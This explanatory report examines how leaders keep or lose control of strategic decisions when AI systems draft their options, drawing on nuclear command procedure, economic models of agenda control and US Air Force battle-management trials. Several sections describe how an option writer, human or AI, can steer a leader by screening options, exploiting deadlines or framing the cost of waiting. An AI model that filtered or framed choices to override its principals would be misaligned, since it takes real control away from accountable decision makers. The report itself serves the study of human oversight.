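# Human authority over AI-generated strategic options under time pressure

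## What a strategic decision consists of and who controls it

Human authority over AI-generated strategic options is the control leaders keep over a major decision when an AI system has drafted their choices. The problem of choosing from a list that other people prepared is much older than AI. Many of the historical cases come from nuclear strategy, because planners wrote the options well in advance for a president who might have minutes to pick one.

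In the United States, the procedure is roughly as follows. When warning sensors indicate incoming missiles, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide nearby carries the nuclear "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick a plan from the book or, if there is time, ask for a different one. The president then reads out identifying codes from a card, and the order goes to the forces. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, cites some analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Nobody in the conference can overrule the president's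 choice, but other people wrote the plans in the book.

### Strategic and tactical decisions

Much of the work on defining a strategic decision comes from the study of business. Eisenhardt and Zbaracki's 1992 review, as summarised in AcaWiki's *Strategic decision making*, describes strategic decisions as infrequent decisions by top management that critically affect an organisation's health and survival, and that are important for the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set. Importance is a loose test, since people disagree about what is important. In *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) look instead at how a decision is tied to choices made at the same time, other actors' choices, and earlier and later choices. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* takes a similar approach, defining strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides the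 remaining ones, and considers how far irreversibility makes a decision strategic.

In this report, a strategic decision has high stakes, is hard to reverse, and determines which goals to pursue as well as how to pursue them. Choosing goals is the main thing that distinguishes it from a tactical decision. A dispatcher who routes an aircraft around a storm already knows that a good route is safe, punctual, and fuel-efficient. The dispatcher can compare routes on those measures, learns within hours how the choice turned out, and can change the route during the flight. High stakes alone don't make a decision strategic, because a bad route can also kill people.

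A president considering a nuclear reply to a nuclear strike on an ally must first decide what the reply is for. It might be meant to persuade the attacker to stop, or to destroy the attacker's remaining weapons. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, treats these as separate purposes. They require different targets. The president cannot determine which purpose to choose by calculations about missiles and targets, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

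Leaders usually divide the labour. In most military matters, as Chambers and colleagues explain, a president gives objectives and guidance and leaves execution to commanders. Nuclear weapons are the exception. The president has to authorise a specific course of action, which is a much more detailed plan of what to do, with what means and in what order. The written option therefore combines purpose and targets, and whoever picks it accepts the writer's view of both unless there is time to examine them separately.

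### The five parts of a decision

Chambers and colleagues divide a nuclear decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. The middle phase includes both writing the options and choosing among them. Different people do these two jobs, so identifying who controls the decision requires treating them separately. It also helps to include later revision of the plan, which gives five parts: assessing the situation, writing the options, selecting one, giving the order, and revising the plan.

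Assessment establishes what has happened and what kind of choice it calls for. In the American nuclear case, satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes and ground radars track the missile. Human analysts then judge whether the warning is credible, given the state of international affairs. The rules require confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Intelligence reports may also indicate what the adversary wants. This assessment shapes the rest of the decision before anyone has mentioned an option, because "a massive attack on our missile fields" and "a few missiles, purpose unclear" lead to different prepared options.

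United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of nuclear forces, has the main responsibility for writing options. It keeps a set of plans that differ in objective, timeframe and other respects. In the fastest emergencies, the president would most likely use these plans unchanged. If there were hours or days to decide, planners could adapt them or write new ones, following the president's guidance.

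Selection means comparing the options, consulting advisers and choosing one or none. Chambers and colleagues repeatedly note that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information, but they warn that delay may sometimes leave the country worse off.

Giving the order means proving that it comes from the president and getting it to the crews. The system must meet what Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. This requirement protects the link between the president's choice and the weapon, but it does not cover how the options are written.

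Revision continues both between and during crises. STRATCOM routinely refines its prepared plans, and the Congressional Research Service describes reviews throughout the Cold War and since. According to analysts outside government, the more recent reviews added options for the president. In a crisis, the result of a first action becomes part of the next assessment.

In practice, people work through these parts out of order. They can spend much of the available time moving back and forth between assessment and options, because a better understanding of the situation changes which courses of action fit it. Cortino and Murphy expect the stages to blur as people work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting information.

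Other sources divide strategic decisions differently. The Pentagon's list, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, has five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Like the list above, it separates planning from deciding, but its last item is force management, the upkeep and training of the forces, where the list above has revision. Mintzberg and his colleagues, who studied strategic decisions in organisations in the 1970s, identified seven routines, which the guide *strategic decision making* gives as recognition, diagnosis, search, design, screening, evaluation and choice, and authorisation. Screening is easy to overlook, but it means that somebody discards options before the person with the right to choose has seen them.

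### Keeping the choice and losing control

Suppose a hospital wants to discharge an elderly man on a Friday. A coordinator gives his daughter a list of three care homes that will hold a place for him until five o'clock. She reads the list, telephones two of the homes and signs for one. She chose freely among the three, but the coordinator had already judged that her father could not manage in his own flat. The list left out a return home with a visiting nurse and another weekend on the ward while the family thought it over. If the care home's staff alone decide in three months whether he should stay, the daughter will also have no say in revising the decision. The coordinator need not have been dishonest in any of this, as there may have been no nurse available.

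The three homes are the **menu**, the set of courses of action that a decision maker sees. A menu may include or omit the choice to wait. The coordinator is the **option writer**, who decides what goes on the menu and how to describe it. Software that produced the same sheet would also be an option writer. The **decision window** is the time between learning that a choice is needed and losing an option, which happens here at five o'clock. Chambers and colleagues use a similar idea for nuclear decisions, and distinguish "constrained" windows of hours or a few days from "highly constrained" ones of minutes.

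The daughter had **formal authority**, the recognised right to make the decision. **Real authority** is effective control over what is decided, and whoever has the information usually holds it. On that Friday, the coordinator held much of the real authority. Economists have built formal models of when different people hold formal and real authority, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

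An American president has formal authority to order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress. John F. Kennedy nevertheless worried about what that authority amounted to in practice. In January 1962 his naval aide prepared questions for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asking whether the president could order a strike in an emergency without first consulting the Chiefs or the secretary of defense, what he would say to the Pentagon's War Room when he called, and how he could prove who he was. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, interprets these questions as a sign that Kennedy did not want to be left saying only "yes" or "no" to a request from the Chiefs. A president limited to those answers would still have full formal authority. According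 to his national security adviser, Kennedy came away expecting to be able to start an emergency conference himself as well as take part in one.

### Language models as option writers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) explains why such programs matter to strategy. Computers had long been good with numbers, but strategists work largely with prose. They read news and reports, and they write plans, memos and speeches. Large enough models, trained on enough text, turned out to be able to answer questions, summarise documents and work through arguments, so they can handle both the reading and the writing.

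Csaszar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 both to write strategic options and to evaluate them. They asked it for three events that could make business schools obsolete, then for a plan that would let a school thrive after one of them, and received a six-point plan. In a separate exercise, they gave it a school's strategy to criticise and got fifteen objections. They also point out that users can request as many scenarios as they like, although the output eventually becomes repetitive. When so many options are available, somebody has to cut the list down to what a leader can read, and this screening becomes a larger share of the work.

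Military and government staffs now use language models to draft options for leaders. The leader still chooses an option and gives the order, but it can be harder than before to say who wrote the options. A staff officer who asks a model for "three ways to strike the missile sites" has already ruled out waiting, and the company that trained the model has influenced which ways it is likely to propose. If the officer then deletes one of the three, the final list has several authors, and the leader may know of only one.

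### Nuclear forces and launch under attack

The United States can deliver long-range nuclear weapons with intercontinental ballistic missiles in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this arrangement began largely because each armed service wanted a share of the arsenal, and the argument that the three complement one another came later. The Air Force deploys 400 silo-based missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, each with one warhead. The Navy has 14 missile submarines, which carry most of the deployed warheads.

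Time pressure comes mainly from the missiles in silos. The United States can detect an attack on the silos, cannot move the missiles to safety, and has a command system designed to allow a prompt launch. A president who learned that an attack was about to destroy the silo-based force would have to choose between firing it and possibly losing it. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find and can take countermeasures, so its missiles would survive the attack. Bombers sit at known air bases, but with enough warning their crews can fly them elsewhere without attacking anyone. Chambers and colleagues think that the pressure to launch the silo-based missiles would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, because a smaller one would leave hundreds of them intact.

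The number of warheads on each missile also matters. Reducing silo-based missiles to one warhead each made the silos less attractive targets. The New START treaty, which had limited the strategic forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Some experts now debate whether to put more warheads back on existing missiles.

Launch under attack means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. Chambers and colleagues prefer the phrase "employ before destruction", partly because the older terms have so many unwanted associations. Successive administrations have kept the option while saying that the country does not rely on it to deter an attack.

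From the early 1960s to 2003, the American nuclear war plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). It gave the president a menu of attack options, some for striking first and others for retaliation. Officials condensed the plan into a "SIOP Execution Handbook" for the president to use in a crisis, and by 1963 they were preparing the handbook for the "football," the briefcase that accompanies the president. According to the History News Network, a tabbed "decisions handbook" lay open in front of Richard Nixon when officers briefed him on the plan.

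## How control passes to whoever writes the options

A president who opened the SIOP handbook in a crisis would have been choosing among plans that other people had put in it. Economists and political scientists have modelled how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control. A leader may know too little to choose anything except what the staff recommend, or may know plenty and still accept a poor option because refusing it would be worse.

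### When the staff know more than the leader

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a leader who knows too little. In their model, a principal, such as a president, holds formal authority, and an agent, such as a planning staff, looks for projects on her behalf. The possible projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that someone who has learned nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one blindly.

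The principal and the agent can both study the projects. The principal works out what each one is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends the project he likes best. The principal could overrule him, but she would be guessing, so she approves. On average, his project is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 called the **congruence** between them. It measures how far the agent's preferred choice also serves the principal. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both would pick the same project.

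The agent therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e. The principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

B[E + (1 − E)eα].

The example below uses invented numbers, with B set at 1, to compare a leader who studies most questions herself with one who relies on a very well-informed staff.

| | Leader studies (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | Leader relies on staff (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) |
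|---|---|---|
| Leader picks the project | 60% | 10% |
| Agent in effect decides | 20% | 85.5% |
| Neither knows enough, nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Leader's benefit if α = 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.784 |
| Leader's benefit if α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The leader signs every decision in both columns, so nobody could tell the two arrangements apart by the signatures. If α is 0.8, relying on the staff gives slightly better results, because far fewer questions go unanswered, and it also saves the leader some work. If α is 0.5, relying on them loses her about a quarter of the benefit. The two arrangements break even at an α of about 0.76. Whether relying on the staff is better therefore depends on congruence, which a leader cannot judge from a list of options.

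Good staff also give the leader less reason to study. If she learns the answer herself she gets B, and if she doesn't she still gets αeB on average, so studying gains her (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, that gain falls from 0.60B to 0.24B as the agent's e rises from 0.5 to 0.95. She studies less, and more decisions pass to the agent. This is sensible if she is right about α. But if she believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, then at e = 0.95 she will put in only the effort that a gain of 0.24B justifies, although studying would gain her 0.525B.

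An agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations keep their bosses somewhat overloaded, because a boss with no time to interfere can credibly promise not to. This argument against interfering is much weaker when the agent is an AI system, because software does not search less thoroughly when a leader plans to check its work, although the people operating it might.

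Low congruence also has different causes in an AI. A human planner may favour a plan because it helps his career or his service. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies this kind of model to public administration, points out that AI systems have no intentions, yet their outputs can still diverge from what the principal wants. The causes include biased training data, developers' errors in specifying the model, and badly defined objectives. A leader who is used to judging advisers by what they stand to gain will therefore see no reason to suspect an AI, even when α is low.

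Even an uninformed principal can sometimes do more than approve. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm her, so she can refuse to sign anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if she can check the evidence quickly, and a well-written rationale is not enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a similar test for research teams: approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation. In the model's terms, these conditions allow E to rise above zero.

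### How urgency reduces checking

Aghion and Tirole also analyzed urgent decisions. The agent makes a proposal, which the principal can investigate before deciding. Each minute of delay loses her a minute of the project's potential earnings, and her chance of discovering anything new falls as she continues. She stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the lost earnings. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't check at all.

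Suppose, for example, that she starts with a 10 percent chance per minute of finding out what the proposal is worth. If α is 0.8, checking is worthwhile only when the project has more than 40 minutes of useful life. If α is 0.5, the threshold falls to 10 minutes. Urgency and trust each reduce scrutiny, so she may not check a trusted adviser's proposal at all when the matter is urgent.

This part of the model fits a product launch better than a nuclear alert, because a new product earns less for each week of delay. In a nuclear alert, waiting may be harmless until the decision window closes and disastrous after that. If so, a leader can keep studying the options until the last safe moment, though a short window leaves her few minutes to do so.

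Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that an agent whose proposal doesn't suit the principal might gain by submitting it late, when she has less time to examine it. An agent has no reason to delay a proposal that suits her. A principal who understands this should look hardest at the plans that arrive last, although in a crisis plans offered in good faith arrive late as well.

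### When refusing is worse than accepting

The other classic model, from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), concerns referendums on local budgets in America. For example, a school superintendent proposes a level of spending. Voters can only approve or reject it, and if they reject it, the law determines what the schools get instead. Everyone in the model knows exactly what they want and what each outcome would bring, so more study would not help a leader in the voters' position. The superintendent, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, wants as large a budget as possible and may sincerely believe that it is good for the community.

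The same logic applies to a single leader and a single option writer. Suppose that plans lie on a scale, say from mild to severe retaliation, where the leader's ideal is 0 and the writer's is 10. The leader dislikes a plan more the further it is from 0, and she considers doing nothing as bad as a plan at 4. The writer then offers a plan at 4, the most severe she will accept. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that ties go to the proposal.) If a deadline makes doing nothing as bad as a plan at 9, the writer offers 9 and she accepts. The deadline alone moved the result from 4 to 9, since neither of them changed their mind about any plan and she learned nothing false.

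Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set the size of the new bridge without regard to the condition of the old one. They proposed testing the model in Oregon, where the school budget a district could levy without a vote depended on a figure from 1916 and in many districts was zero. If the model is right, those districts should end up with larger budgets than similar districts that could levy an adequate budget without a vote.

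When Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which would make agencies justify their programmes from scratch, Romer and Rosenthal warned that the reviews could strengthen the agencies, since a busy Congress would approve almost anything to stop an important programme from falling to zero. In a crisis too, whoever writes the options has less power when rejecting them all would lead to a tolerable result rather than a harsh one. In nuclear strategy, forces that can survive an attack make it less dangerous for a president to turn down every launch option.

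In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it. A military staff can influence how the leader sees the fallback, because the people or software that write the options usually also describe what will happen if she waits. If waiting is really as bad as a 4 but she believes from the description that it is a 9, she will accept a plan at 9, just as she would if the deadline were real. The description of inaction therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the plans.

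A council or cabinet that decides in stages may be in an even weaker position. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each starting from the result of the last vote. Under a condition that holds in many realistic settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters see what she is doing. The result requires several voters because the setter can win each step with a different majority, whereas a single leader with settled preferences could stop agreeing.

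### Adding an option or a second option writer

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter has power because nobody else can put a proposal forward, a condition they call barriers to entry. If the leader can add her own plan at 0, she picks it, and it no longer matters how bad inaction is. Even a rough plan helps. If the best she can draft in the time available is at 3, the setter cannot get her to accept anything above 3. She may never need to use her plan, as long as the setter knows she has it.

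A second option writer can do the same job, but the choice of rival matters. With inaction still at 9, a rival whose ideal is 6 offers 6, which the leader prefers to 9. The original setter could win her back only by going below 6, which he would like even less, so the result stays at 6. If the rival's ideal is instead −10, on the opposite side of the leader, the setter offers 9, the rival counters with −8, the setter comes down to 7, and so on until they meet at 0. Competition gives the leader her ideal, though neither writer shares it, because it lies between theirs.

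*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI advisers. In its model, a user consults several AI systems whose aims each differ somewhat from hers. If some weighted mixture of their aims comes close to her own, competition among them can serve her about as well as a single perfectly aligned adviser. This condition is easier to meet when the systems are more diverse. In simulations of a version where the user tries several systems and keeps the best, competition reliably helped as long as the condition roughly held.

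These results are encouraging, but they come from proofs and simulations of idealised advisers. A leader with eight minutes cannot hear out three of them. Models that different companies trained on much the same text may also lean the same way, like the rivals at 6 and 10, and competition between them would then still leave her far from what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether limited competition among agenda setters would remove their power or only reduce it.

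### Models of AI as a strategist

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks how much formal authority an AI would need to run a firm's strategy. In his model, which extends *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, a firm faces three linked decisions, each belonging to a manager. The strategist, who may be a person or an AI, investigates one decision and announces what the manager should do. If the strategist has control, the announced choice takes effect. If the strategist has only influence, the manager follows the advice with a probability Gans calls agreement.

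Formal control adds less as managers agree more with a strategist's advice, and it adds nothing when they always follow the advice and are as confident in it as the strategist. In one of Gans's invented examples, managers follow an AI's advice on supply chains 85 percent of the time and a human strategist's 70 percent of the time. On entering a new market, they follow the AI 40 percent of the time and the human 80 percent. Formal control would therefore add little for the AI on supply chains, where its analysis is strongest, but the AI would need it for its advice to prevail on the new market.

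Gans presents this as advice on how to get value from an AI strategist. It also means that the more people trust an AI, the less their formal authority restrains it. In *AI as strategist*, a plainer magazine version from winter 2026, Gans tells leaders to ask which decisions an AI should make and which it should "merely inform". Aghion and Tirole's model shows why the decisions an AI only informs aren't automatically safe, since informing a busy leader is how an agent gains effective control over a decision.

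Gans's assumptions deserve some doubt. He calls his picture of AI a caricature and admits that the split between analytical machines and intuitive people partly repeats a stereotype. He expects managers to resist an AI's advice on questions of judgement, where little data supports it. But language models write fluent arguments about those questions, so managers could often accept the advice without good evidence for it.

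*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Aghion and Tirole's distinction more directly. It treats the AI as a member of the organisation whose delegated authority changes as evidence about its performance comes in. This seems sensible for decisions that recur every week, but strategic decisions are rare. An AI that has drafted options for a hundred exercises may never have drafted one for a real nuclear crisis, so there would be little relevant evidence for adjusting its authority.

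*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines how tightly a model's vendor limits what the model recommends. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation delegating judgement to an AI whose limits a vendor has already set. An organisation can retrain its staff, change their incentives or replace them. With a commercial model, it can rewrite the prompts but usually cannot change the training.

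Park measures how hard it is to reverse a model's recommendation by calculating how far the model must move from its usual behaviour to reach an even split, using a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. A model that recommends the cautious option 99 percent of the time when asked neutrally must move about three times as far as one that recommends it 90 percent of the time. If the vendor's training allows less movement than a model needs, no prompt will reverse its advice, however good the reasons for doing so.

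Park then tested models on 20 business scenarios with two options each. The tests included Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which vendors use to steer a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some of that rigidity is desirable, because the same limits stop a model from recommending something dangerous. The study does not cover organisations that host a model themselves and control its alignment, as a large military might.

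### Whether AI narrows or widens command choice

A Royal Australian Air Force summary for officers warns that AI can shrink a commander's choice by filtering the options beforehand, leaving people to approve options they never really examined. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, focuses mostly on doing this to an enemy. She argues that power increasingly comes from structuring choices, by filtering information and ordering options, and that this can also leave political leaders less opportunity to step in. She wants people to influence how the system frames a problem from the start, as well as approve its answer at the end. Both sources make arguments about what could happen and do not measure how many options a commander has lost.

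The US Air Force officers working on these systems tend to say the opposite. Colonel John Ohlund, in ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026), says that machines explore many courses of action and so keep options open as a situation develops. Air Force Reserve Command reports that in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

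Ohlund and the Australian summary could both be right, because Ohlund describes the options a machine generates and the summary describes those a commander sees. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At a minute each, reading 300 options would take five hours. If a commander sees five of them, about 98 percent have been discarded, and whoever set the ranking rules has helped write the commander's options.

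Human staffs have always gained control by writing the options, so AI introduces no new mechanism. It differs in speed, in volume, and in how many staffs can depend on one system. Aghion and Tirole open with shareholders who barely control their board, a board that top executives may dominate, and executives who often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. They add that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans and recommendations, not an AI commander. The distinction matters for who may order lethal force, but a staff officer is still the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model.

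Faster drafting could raise or lower the leader's E. If a draft takes ten seconds instead of an hour, she could spend the rest of the hour questioning it, and her E would rise. But if her organisation then allows only ten minutes for the whole decision, her E would fall. There are also too many options for people to screen unaided, so they are likely to hand the screening to software as well.

There is less historical precedent for many staffs using a single model. Gans counts it as an advantage that one AI can explain the same strategy to every manager at once, without the distortions that arise as a message passes down a hierarchy. But every manager can then also receive a strategy with the same omission. Two human planning staffs with different training and loyalties might each notice what the other left out. If both draft with the same model, a leader who asks the second staff for an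 independent opinion may get much the same list of options.

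## How AI systems generate options and how good the options are

When software drafts the options, much of what the commander sees depends on steps that stay hidden. The system takes in the commander's stated goals and data about the situation. It produces candidate plans, rejects those that break a physical limit, scores and ranks the rest, and displays a few.

### From commander's intent to a ranked list

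The process starts with the **commander's intent**, a broad statement of what an operation should achieve. Suppose a Navy ship has lost power and is drifting towards a hostile coast. The commander wants it kept safe for four hours, until a tug arrives, without her own side firing first. Her staff add data on the aircraft, weapons and fuel available. In one Air Force trial that included a similar problem, the briefing material ran to about 20 pages, with spreadsheets listing missiles, jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

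Next the software generates candidate plans. This step is slow for people because a plan has many parts. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes an Air Force captain who describes needing a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. With ten options for each part, there are 10,000 combinations. A person tries a handful, while an ordinary search program can try them all. A language model writes plans as text, so it can propose things that nobody put on a list, including things that don't exist.

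The software then tests each plan against limits such as fuel, range, timing and available forces. A patrol aircraft with five hours of fuel that needs 45 minutes to fly each way can stay over the ship for three and a half hours. It fails the four-hour test unless the plan adds a tanker or a second aircraft. The software checks only the limits somebody thought to include. If nobody wrote a rule about cloud, a plan that relies on an infrared sensor will pass even when cloud would block the sensor's view.

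The system then scores the remaining plans. Suppose there are two for the ship. Fighters would arrive fast but leave little in reserve, so they score 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for reserves. A patrol aircraft with a drone scores 5 and 8. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total, the fighters win by 7.2 to 5.9, but at 40 percent the patrol aircraft wins by 6.8 to 5.4. The ranking changes at about 56 percent. Choosing the weight means choosing priorities, and a programmer may have done that months before the ship lost power.

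People therefore shape the process at nearly every step, but the commander may be personally involved only in the first and the last. The colonel in charge of one trial told DefenseScoop that the machines ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Intent is expressed in prose, so a person or a model first had to turn it into criteria a program could use to rank options. Collins reports that the tools usually gave reasons for their rankings. Those reasons help an operator question the order of the list, but not the omission of plans the software had already discarded.

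Errors can enter at each of these points. The data may be wrong, possibly because an enemy deliberately corrupted it. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, decoy formations and spoofed signals can distort a system's picture of the battlefield without anyone touching the software. A mistake in the data or the rules is worse than a mistake in a single plan because it can affect every option on the list.

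### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known tests of such tools are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025. In each sprint, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one function in a formal model of battle management. The sprints tested different things, so their figures shouldn't be combined.

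| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognising something that calls for action | Matching a weapon system to a known target | Writing courses of action |
| Reported speed | Seven times faster with AI | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people |
| Reported quality | No more mistakes than people | "On par" with people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

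Edwards (2025) reports in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that the Air Force called the function in the first round "perceived actionable entity". Two companies each produced 6,000 solutions in the second round.

Six industry teams and one military team took part in DASH 2. The developers watched crews work without help before building their tools. At the end, human-only teams competed against teams of people and machines, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

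Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. From those numbers, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI was about 400 times faster per option. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a 16-fold gain in speed and a 30-fold gain in options. His figures are hard to reconcile with Claude's, since ten options is only about three times as many as three. The two sets of figures may describe different comparisons, such as software alone and software with a crew.

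Claude also said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle. In his example, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. An operator would need to know the sensor and the forecast to catch that mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more positive official account, describing the software as about as accurate as people. That is consistent with what Claude said if the human plans failed about as often. In one case, it reports, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so a single flaw caused at least two thirds of the bad recommendations. Asking that tool for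 more options would have repeated the same mistake, although a tester who found the flaw could have removed all of those errors at once. Without that fix, a list of five options from the tool would have contained one or two bad ones on average.

### What the 97 percent measures

The most frequently quoted figures come from DASH 3, in which seven teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48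 percent of their options met the same standard.

Henley doesn't name the judges of viability or describe how they decided. In War on the Rocks, the term means whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. This standard is useful, but it is close to the one the software would use to filter plans. A tool that tests every plan against the fuel figures in the briefing material will do well when the judges look at fuel. Without the scoring rules, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between 97 and 48 percent comes from better plans and how much from fewer arithmetic errors. Both improvements would be valuable, but only the first would show better military judgement.

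The comparison also sets the best of several AI tools against typical human crews. The human figure would presumably have been higher if the Air Force had used only its best crew. The average for all the tools would have been lower than 97 percent, unless they all did equally well.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the best tool had prepared the data thoroughly, standardising it, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material into a form its software could use. The reported time of under a minute does not include this work. In a real crisis with unfamiliar data, preparation could take up part of the time available for a decision, or the tool might have to run without it.

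The human operators were working outside their normal training. Most had experience in air operations, but the problems also covered other areas, such as electronic warfare. One operator was a junior airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure and used unclassified stand-ins for the networks they knew. The operators got the same briefing as the machines but forgot parts of it. Experienced planners working on familiar problems might do much better than 48 percent. But crises are often unfamiliar and stressful, so these difficulties were realistic.

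The organisers couldn't fully model weather in the simulation, so they introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 may therefore not have tested the tools much on errors like the one Claude described in DASH 2, which involved weather. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented outputs presented as fact). One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start.

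Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force's model requires to produce an executable plan. In May 2026 the service combined tools from the earlier rounds in a larger experiment called MASH. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, Host (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed a marked gain in speed, though the data were still being analyzed.

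MASH also involved work that crosses lines of authority. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) explains that air battle managers can't order space or cyber operations but do prepare information for those operations. An AI tool that helps these managers can therefore influence decisions well beyond their authority.

### Agent Network and Thunderforge

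The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI while these experiments continue. It launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the system continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. In August the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform for planning and logistics work that involves many documents.

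Agent Network combines assessment and option writing, which the nuclear procedure keeps more separate. A commander using it may receive the options with the news that prompted them. She would then have less opportunity to question the system's assessment, and an error in it would affect every option. The description in War on the Rocks is second-hand and covers the system's purpose, not test results like those from DASH.

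Thunderforge is an older project for planning across a whole theatre of war. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. Scale AI leads the work, with Anduril and Microsoft among its partners, and the first intended users were the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon and Scale AI, which both had an interest in the project's success, described faster planning as a goal in their announcements. That stated goal is not evidence of how good the plans turn out to be.

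Vendors' claims are hard to check against the DASH results because the Air Force did not identify the companies in its report on DASH 3. A company that says its planning software does well in military trials could be the one that scored 97 percent or one of the others.

### A language-model assistant in a site-protection simulation

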